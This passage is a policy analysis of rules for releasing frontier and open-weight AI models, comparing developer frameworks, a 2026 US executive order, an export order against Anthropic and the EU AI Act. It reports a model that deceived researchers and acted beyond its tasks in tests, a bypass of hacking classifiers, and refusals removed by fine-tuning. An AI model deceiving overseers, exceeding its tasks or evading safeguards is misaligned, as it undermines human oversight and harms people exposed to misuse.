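
This approach builds on guidance from July 2024 by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. The guidance divided responsibility for open models among the developers who publish them, the people who adapt them, the companies that host them and the makers of applications. But nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for open weights. Tse and colleagues adapt existing thresholds for that purpose, though they do not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to do harm.

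### The Centre for Future Generations' tiers

In a 2025 proposal for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan and colleagues recommend that models be released more openly the safer they are shown to be. Most models could remain freely downloadable. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. Other researchers could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

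The arrangement for researchers is modelled on medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which gives health data only to approved users who meet security standards. But one careless or dishonest researcher can release a model to everybody. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and copies were on file-sharing sites about a week later. A sandbox avoids this risk but prevents some research that requires the weights.

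The two proposals also differ on who sets the thresholds. Tse and colleagues leave the classification mostly to developers and their internal committees. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biology, because formal international standards take too long. They recommend safety cases, structured arguments that link a precise safety claim to its evidence.

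An outside standard would make it harder for a company to approve its own product, but experts might not agree on one. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, by the US National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation. Both found that current systems could not create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. The academies focused on specialised design tools and expressed little urgency, while RAND examined general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance. A threshold based on the academies' report would probably permit releases that one based on RAND's would block.

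Özcan and colleagues also place more of the burden of proof on the developer, who should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be controlled. David Krueger told Canadian lawmakers that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a strict reading of this rule would keep nearly every frontier model out of the fully open tier. The zone framework is more permissive because it lets developers weigh the added risk against the benefits.

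### What developers' own frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. According to OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

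A critique posted soon after the 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It expressed less concern about misuse of hosted models, since OpenAI could withdraw one after small-scale misuse and before anything worse happened. Developers cannot withdraw published weights in this way.

OpenAI applied these thresholds to gpt-oss before publishing its weights. But the framework lets the company change its requirements in response to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder reported the condition that the overall level of risk must not increase.

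The release of GPT-6 Astra shows that a Critical rating does not necessarily stop a launch. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first of its kind.

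Two days later, organisations in the Daybreak Access programme became the first users, and paying customers were due to follow within days, Axios reported in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. According to OpenAI, the model can also refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

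Meta's April 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* addresses weights more directly by listing open release as one of several kinds of deployment. Meta first tests a model without its safeguards. If the model could "substantially contribute" to one of the listed routes to catastrophe, Meta may deploy it only after showing that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. One such route is the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws that would take a team of experts at least a month to find. Meta also promises to publish a report on every frontier release and to update the report if it releases the weights of a closed model. This would improve on 2025, when Meta published Llama 4's weights without a public assessment against its own framework, as Özcan and colleagues noted.

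Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk makes the decision. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that the company announced an independent board structure for model releases in August 2026. At the same time, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched in closed form five days earlier. Such a public promise makes it harder for a board to refuse a release, although Meta did add safety training before it released Muse Spark Open in October.

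The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework treats weights partly as something to protect from theft. Zhang quotes its judgement that the people who would gain most from help with weapons of mass destruction have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be capable thieves. This is a reason to accept moderate security for a closed model, but not a reason to think an open one is safe, because the same people could download it.

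The 2 April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes possible biological attackers in some detail, from people with undergraduate science degrees to expert-backed teams. Zhang found no comparable description of a hacker. Five days after that version appeared, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Outsiders could not have predicted this restriction, Anthropic's most important, from the attackers its policy described.

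### The frameworks side by side

| Question | Zone framework | Centre for Future Generations | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A red or yellow line, adjusted for open weights | Ability above a threshold that safety institutes help set | High or Critical capability | A substantial contribution to a listed catastrophe |
| Evidence | Attacks on the developer's own model, audits, comparison with other models | A safety case | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tests before and after safeguards, and a public report |
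| Who gets access | Vetted researchers, auditors and approved users | Credentialed researchers; others through a sandbox | For GPT-6 Astra, selected organisations and then paying customers | Depends on the deployment, from internal use to open release |
| End of a stage | Risk becomes broadly acceptable | Developer demonstrates safety | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
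| If the judgement was wrong | Hosts and download sites respond | Security rules reduce the chance of leaks | OpenAI can restrict or withdraw a hosted model | Meta responds to the incident and updates its report |
| Who decides | The developer's internal bodies | The developer, under outside standards | OpenAI's leaders, after internal advice | A senior executive |

The frameworks are weakest at specifying what ends a stage. Each states a goal, but none sets a date or a measurable result that would require a developer to widen access. A company can therefore keep a profitable restriction, or declare its safeguards sufficient as soon as it wants to launch.

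### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model, M. Working mostly by itself, M finds and exploits flaws in popular software. The same work would take a team of experts six weeks and cost much more. M still needs a person to guide it through attacks on well-protected systems. It has graduate-level knowledge of biology but doesn't give novices meaningful help in creating a biological threat. M refuses nearly all malicious requests, but fine-tuning removes almost all of these refusals.

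Hacking, rather than biology, decides the matter under all three frameworks, provided that fine-tuning doesn't raise M's ability in biology much. M would probably be rated High but not Critical under OpenAI's framework, and it fits the route to catastrophe through undiscovered software flaws in Meta's. In the zone framework, it belongs in the yellow zone, or in the red zone if it crosses the line for hacking, which the table assumes it does not.

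| Framework | Hosted access | Weights, if no open model is as good | Weights, after a rival publishes an equal model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone framework | Yes, in stages | Not yet | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Yes, with safeguards | No | Possibly |
| Meta | Yes, with safeguards | No | No |

The three frameworks give the same result until the rival acts. The zone framework requires tests of modified copies, so M's refusals in the version the developer plans to publish are not enough for approval. OpenAI also tested modified copies of gpt-oss, and Meta sets its risk level before adding safeguards. All three can therefore allow hosted access, where filters and account bans still work, while withholding the weights.

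The frameworks' verdicts differ after the rival's release because they compare M with different things. Meta asks whether M makes an attack much cheaper or faster than in a world without frontier AI. The rival's model is frontier AI, so Meta's baseline excludes it. OpenAI's rule allows a comparison with what competitors have released, and one more copy of an ability that is already public may add little to overall risk. Tse and colleagues likewise consider the added risk minimal when a model only offers abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. But they also require that the risk from modified copies be broadly acceptable and that developers watch the cumulative trend. Whether M could enter the green zone depends on whether assessors count all the harm M could do or only the harm it adds.

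Meta's baseline keeps small steps from adding up, but it could lead Meta to withhold M after attackers already have an equal model. OpenAI's rule prevents this, but if every developer adopted it, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Meta may not always follow its written baseline. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited sources as saying that the company wanted to make sure its open models did not "add new levels of safety risk", which sounds more like a comparison with existing models.

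The verdicts also differ if M needs a skilled person to direct it throughout but lets that person do a month's hacking in a few days. The critique of OpenAI's framework pointed out that the High threshold for hacking refers to "automating" the work, and that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates anything. M might then fall below High. Meta's framework also counts assistance, because one of its other routes to catastrophe covers any substantial contribution that makes a damaging break-in much cheaper or faster, so M could still face restrictions there.

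### Why real frameworks are hard to compare

Everybody can agree on the facts about an invented model, but developers assess real models with different tests and different assumptions about the attacker. Zhang gives the example of how many attempts a test allows. If a model solves a hacking task on 5% of independent attempts, it has a 23% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. One developer could therefore correctly report that the model usually fails, and another that it almost always succeeds.

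Zhang compares the situation to ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. A 2022 analysis found that the scores of six major rating agencies correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies measured different things. AI developers also measure different things, and one company's documents can differ from each other. Fortune reported that in 2025 OpenAI moved the risk of political manipulation from its *Preparedness Framework* to its terms of service. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on legal compliance, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

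Developers also keep some of their evidence confidential. Meta may remove trade secrets from its reports, and it does not publish every step of its catastrophe scenarios. Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon could help somebody make one. But outsiders cannot tell whether a developer withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

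Open-weight models are also harder to assess because the assessor has to judge modified versions that do not exist yet. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They also warn that tests of how long such safeguards last can mislead reviewers. Safeguards that survive every attack the developer tried may still be broken soon afterwards by someone else.

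Even with years of experience, researchers could not settle which framework works best, because they cannot observe what would have happened without a delay. If no serious attack occurs while a developer restricts a model, the restriction may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. Comparing models under different rules helps only a little, since developers tend to restrict the models they consider most dangerous. Researchers can count the repairs defenders make during a stage, as they did for Project Glasswing, but can only estimate how many attacks those repairs prevented.

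### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks.

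This is good evidence that an internal release rule can stop a product. OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a very competitive market and publicly admitted why, which companies are reluctant to do. But it lost less than it might have, because it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than a month earlier.

Outsiders could verify very little of this. "The bar" could mean a score, a list of forbidden behaviours or the opinion of a few executives, and the phrase does not show how far below it the model fell. OpenAI's rules for such cases were also still changing. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety evidence before continuing certain frontier training runs, and described the company's framework for this as unfinished.

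The usual disclosure promises do not require a report on a model that fails and is never released. OpenAI promised in 2025 to publish its findings with each frontier release, and Meta's reports also accompany releases. The public therefore learns most about models that passed, although the failures would reveal more about where a company sets its threshold for release.

The zone framework also has a gap that matters for a model with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their analysis of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Their red lines include loss of control, so a model that behaved this badly in tests might still be kept from release. But tests can miss such behaviour, and a developer that discovers it only after publishing the weights cannot withdraw the model.

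## Government permission and testing before release

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra under its own standard. Governments have begun to take part in such decisions, through arrangements that differ in how much choice they leave the developer. Under voluntary early access, officials examine a model before release only if the developer agrees, and they cannot forbid the release. Under mandatory testing, the developer cannot refuse the test. A licensing requirement goes further by making it unlawful to release the model without government approval.

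| Arrangement | Can the developer skip the test? | Can it release the model if officials object? | American example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary early access | Yes | Yes | The framework that followed the June executive order |
| Mandatory testing | No | Yes, unless officials also have a power to block | Proposed by Anthropic; not federal law |
| Government licence | Depends on the conditions | No | The export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |

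These arrangements overlap in practice. A developer may agree to a voluntary request because it knows that officials could issue an order instead.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Weeks earlier, he had withdrawn a previous version when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

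The order sets up a process with four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and choose a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides after consulting other officials. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
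3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the trusted-partner stage, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The test for a covered frontier model is only about hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus would not count unless it was also good at breaking into computers.

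Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Cooper and colleagues describe this as an explicit prohibition, which is too strong. The clause prevents officials from using this part of the order as the legal basis for a compulsory permit, but it does not change their powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

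The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold, and that people outside government cannot comment on the threshold, although they usually can when federal agencies set standards. The government can reasonably keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn from them which skills officials fear most, but secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify.

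The order also addresses the slow repairs that limited Project Glasswing. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that coordinates scans for flaws, confirms the findings and sets priorities for patches. A month of early access would protect more people if the clearinghouse could speed up repairs.

### What the August framework covers

Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* puts the agencies' deadline for finishing the test and designing the voluntary framework at 1 August. Officials confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete and went through it with more than ten companies at the White House the next day. They did not publish it, so outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended.

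Axios reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities that poses a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Several officials would share the review, and no single agency would be in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing a near-final model makes the results more relevant to the released product but leaves less time to fix a serious fault.

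The framework also limits employees' access to a model under review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reads this as applying to the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework addresses a danger that release rules usually miss, which is harm from unreleased models. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, involved a model that OpenAI had never released.

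The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. According to the Daily Signal, officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering extending it to open weights. Tech Brew suggests that open-weight models were left out because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards, so a safety review would achieve little.

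This is a good reason not to rely on a review of safeguards, but it doesn't justify skipping the review. Officials could test what a model does after someone has removed its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The exclusion makes more sense as a judgement about which developers would take part, since the open-weight models that most worry American officials are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to hand them to an American intelligence agency.

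Little more became public in the following months. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's part in the testing in late August but would not name the companies involved. The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without published results, outsiders cannot judge whether the reviews have found anything that developers had missed.

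### The export order against Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells an individual company that it needs an export licence for particular transactions. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. This applied even to foreign persons living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

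The letter came three days after both models launched. An American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the classifiers that kept Fable's users from its hacking abilities. The bypass reportedly let users get Fable to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology policy, attributes the order to this concern and, apparently, to a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive.

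If the bypass worked as reported, it removed the main difference between Fable and Mythos, which gave officials a serious reason to act quickly. But demanding that Anthropic repair the classifiers or suspend Fable would have addressed the fault more directly than a rule about nationality.

The rule covered foreign users, but Anthropic could not separate them from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. The Americans who lost access included Mythos 5's vetted users, who had never needed the bypass.

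A second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but did not cover Fable 5. The more dangerous version came back first, which made sense because its users had passed checks, while the public version's safety depended on classifiers that someone had defeated. On 30 June, after 18 days, the department ended the controls on both models, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records.

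OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol began on the same day as the exemptions. OpenAI called it voluntary, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes it to pressure from the administration. Both descriptions can be accurate, because OpenAI had received no public order but had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight.

### Whether remote access is an export

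The Commerce Department relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require an export licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds require something that the department may control and an act that counts as exporting it. Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5, which runs on a server in Virginia, to check a program. The weights stay in Virginia, and only the question and the answer cross the border. If the engineer had received a copy of the weights, it would be much easier to call the transaction an export.

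Mayer Brown gives several reasons to doubt that the engineer's access qualifies. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department's export bureau advised businesses that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because lawmakers sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

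It is also unclear whether the department has the authority to control a model. The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter did not identify any item for which Mythos or Fable was necessary. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered certain model weights but did not treat a model itself as controlled technology.

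The government could make a narrower argument about the model's outputs, the text and code it sends to users. Just Security distinguishes control of these outputs from control of the model's weights. If Fable wrote a working attack for someone in another country, the code might itself be controlled technology, and sending it might be an export even though the weights had not moved. The reported bypass would then matter legally, because it let the public version produce such code. But this argument would not easily cover the engineer in Toronto, who received an answer that contained nothing dangerous.

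The worldwide scope is the hardest part of the letter to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that the model's reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation names particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person in every country, and the firm knows of no precedent for that. Officials needed an order that would work immediately, and a worldwide rule is simpler to enforce than a list of countries, but neither reason gave them more legal authority.

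Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the directive, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The withdrawal may leave the court with nothing to decide, and the department could then use the same legal theory again without a ruling on it. Under that theory, any American cloud company whose security product can find software flaws might also need an export licence to serve foreign customers or to let its own foreign engineers maintain the product.

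Mayer Brown suggests that the department could be clearer by identifying the technical abilities that concern it and publishing a control in a temporary category of the export rules. Every developer would then know what the government regarded as dangerous and would be less likely to learn about a restriction after launching a model.

### Where export controls can still act on open weights

The shutdown worked within hours because Anthropic ran the models itself or through cloud partners. If it had published the weights on 9 June, copies could have spread to many countries in the three days before the letter arrived, and Anthropic could not have switched them off.

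In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the lawyer Joe Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints, meaning places that a product or a user must pass through. His analysis is useful because it shifts attention away from the downloaded file. The American policy debate includes several possible chokepoints, though none stops a person who already has a copy and a computer able to run it.

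A government order would have the most effect at the point of publication. A government could forbid developers in its territory to upload dangerous weights without an export licence. Just Security objects that controls on open models would require developers to check who their customers are, which would destroy the open access that makes such models useful, and that export rules do little about misuse at home. The loss of open access is a strong objection to controls on ordinary models, but it is the purpose of the rule for the few models that a government considers too dangerous to publish. An American licence requirement might also face a constitutional challenge, because it would forbid publication in advance and courts have not settled whether weights count as protected speech.

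Governments could also restrict access to chips. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, arguing that Chinese developers cannot surpass American models without them. Chip controls hinder the training of new models and make it harder to run the largest existing ones. They work slowly and affect harmless models as well as dangerous ones. An essay in Lawfare goes further and calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its technology to rivals.

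The 2025 proposal that Axios describes would instead make American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. But a host in another country can serve the same weights, and a criminal group that rents its own servers doesn't need a commercial host.

### Proposals to test every capable model

In the July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called for mandatory tests of both open and closed models. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The proposal is much wider than the August framework, which covers one danger and only closed models.

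Amodei wants these tests, rather than an assumption, to settle whether open models are more dangerous. This makes sense only if the tests match how each model is released. Testing open and hosted models with their refusals intact would underestimate the danger of the open ones, while modifying both before testing would ignore the filters that make the hosted ones safer. A fair rule has to set the same limit on harm for both but test them differently, and open models would probably fail more often.

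Someone must also be able to act on the test results. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, Anthropic wants the government to be able to block the deployment of high-risk models. Google proposed an independent body, supported by industry and overseen by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. OpenAI wanted one federal standard instead of differing state laws. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, hoped several states would first pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt for the whole country.

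Members of both parties in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have a civilian-led federal body oversee frontier models. Nolan quotes Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, as saying that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November. It would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training as well as release. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

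This wait has a different purpose from the 30-day review in the June order. The review applies before a developer shares a model with partners, so it would not necessarily stop the developer's own researchers from using the model to write code and design experiments for its successor. If the model had a hidden fault, such as a tendency to deceive, that work could pass the fault on before anyone outside the company had seen the model. Under Amodei's plan, a laboratory that produced a much stronger model every six months would do between a third and a half of each cycle's research without its newest system.

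That could be expensive if competitors did not wait. Raschka's index put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the closed model it matched, so a 90-day wait is about as long as the American lead in general ability. This comparison overstates the cost, because a laboratory could keep selling the old model and doing research with the new one during the wait. Still, it explains why a company might accept the rule only if its rivals had to follow it too.

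### The White House Accord

The administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

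- controls inside the company that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told AI companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. On the same day, Senate opponents blocked a bill that would have made review mandatory.

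More definite commitments followed. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the six companies would form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will be in place a month before there are agreed standards to check against.

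Such an audit can reveal that a company has ignored its own rules, which is useful after a year in which several signatories' models broke into outside systems during tests. But it does not give the government a model to examine, and no audit finding would make a release unlawful. The accord also suits hosted models better than open ones, because companies that publish weights, as Meta and Nvidia do, cannot monitor a model running on somebody else's computer.

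### Capture, secrecy and rivals abroad

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry, or part of it, shapes the rules to its own advantage. Large companies can afford evaluators, secure facilities and lawyers, and they already run most of the tests that a law would require. A smaller competitor would have to pay for all of this before its first major release.

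Amodei's exemption partly answers the objection, since a start-up with a weak model would have no duties. But the duties would begin when its model became good enough to compete with Anthropic's, which is when they would help Anthropic most. A power to block training, on the other hand, would apply first to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The plan could protect both the public and Anthropic's market. Whether it amounts to capture depends mainly on who sets the threshold and who pays for the tests.

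The August framework is more vulnerable to this criticism than a public law would be. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. Smaller laboratories and developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. But the framework excludes open weights, which could help these developers by sparing them a month's delay while they try to catch up. Axios expects the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, so its direct burden on small developers is probably light. Their larger disadvantage is not knowing the rules or who will be chosen as a trusted partner.

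The government's discretion worries people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said of the framework, "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and for the basis of the export order. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Yicai that the system amounts to "soft compliance", because companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

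*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the wider change as decisions about access moving out of open politics and into national security. Some secrecy is unavoidable when officials discuss how a model could attack a power grid, but a law can keep the test questions secret and still specify the types of danger covered, the length of the review, the duty to give reasons and a right of appeal. Anthropic's customers had none of these protections under the June letter. A published permit system could therefore be less arbitrary than a voluntary scheme backed by emergency orders, even though it would restrict developers more on paper.

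Better procedures cannot solve the problem of foreign developers. Stratfor warned that limits on American releases could slow innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Ropes & Gray doubts that foreign developers would want to submit models to an American intelligence agency, and thinks their governments might object. The United States could require tests before a foreign model is sold to American businesses, but attackers do not get their models through such sales. Amodei concedes that testing has to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since an engineered pandemic would also threaten China.

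Tests that covered only American companies would still have some value. Those companies usually reach a dangerous ability first, so testing their models could give officials and defenders a few months' warning before an open-weight model offers the same ability. The warning would be shorter if American developers waited while foreign competitors did not.

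## How the EU, China and the United States treat open-weight models in law

A law can set lighter duties for developers who publish their models' weights, because other people can study and build on those models. It can set the same duties for every developer, whether or not they publish. Or it can restrict publication as a danger, because nobody can recall the weights. The EU gives lighter duties to ordinary open models but treats open and closed models alike once they are powerful enough. China supports open release and has drafted export controls that would be easier on open-source technology. The US government encourages American open models and increasingly treats Chinese ones as a threat, while state laws on frontier models draw little distinction between open and closed models.

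### The EU's exemption for free and open-source models

The EU's AI Act sets four main duties for companies that supply general-purpose models, listed in the European Commission's *Article 53*. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation and show it to the authorities on request;
- give information to businesses that build the model into their products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
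- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and from the requirement to appoint a representative, unless they pose "systemic risk". The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what went into it, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains.

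The exemption therefore does little more than reduce a developer's paperwork. In *Open Source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 calls it "largely formal" and describes the underlying idea of open source as minimalist, because that idea guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model.

The Act also covers companies that have no office in Europe and charge nothing for their models. The European Commission (2025) counts a first upload to a public download site as placing a model on the EU market, if the developer uploads it in the course of business. Moonshot therefore falls under the Act because it uploads its models to Hugging Face.

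A developer can avoid the EU's legal duties by clearly excluding distribution and use of its model in the EU, including use inside other companies' products. A company that then brings the model into the EU as part of a product takes on those duties. Meta's terms for Llama 4's multimodal models probably don't meet this condition, because they still allow Europeans to use products that others have built on the models.

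### Which licences qualify

The Commission explained its interpretation of the exemption in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* groups the exemption's conditions under three headings.

The licence must let people obtain the model without paying, use it for any purpose, change it, and share it with or without changes. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify. Neither does one that requires extra permission once a company has more than a certain number of users, as Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* also notes. The developer may require credit, or require that modified versions carry the same terms.

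The developer must not make money from the model itself. Charging for commercial use counts as making money, even if universities can use the model for free, and so does offering the model only with paid support. The developer may sell optional extras, such as a stronger version.

Finally, the developer must publish the weights, a description of the architecture, and instructions that are good enough for others to use the model.

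This test is looser than the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition in two ways. The Commission doesn't require training code or a full description of the data, so many models that fail the OSI's test could pass. It also accepts specific and proportionate limits on uses that pose a serious risk to safety or fundamental rights, while the OSI forbids such limits. A developer that bans the use of its model in weapons could therefore keep the EU exemption without meeting the OSI's definition.

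### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 under the EU test

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which sets almost no conditions. Kimi K3's licence requires most hosting companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot before they sell access to the model.

| Condition | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may use it for any purpose | Yes | No, because large hosts need a separate agreement |
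| Anyone may change and share it | Yes | Yes, with conditions |
| No payment for the model | Yes | Doubtful, since Moonshot can charge large hosts |
| Weights, architecture and instructions published | Yes | Probably |
| Below the threshold for systemic risk | Probably | Uncertain |
| Result | Probably exempt | Not exempt |

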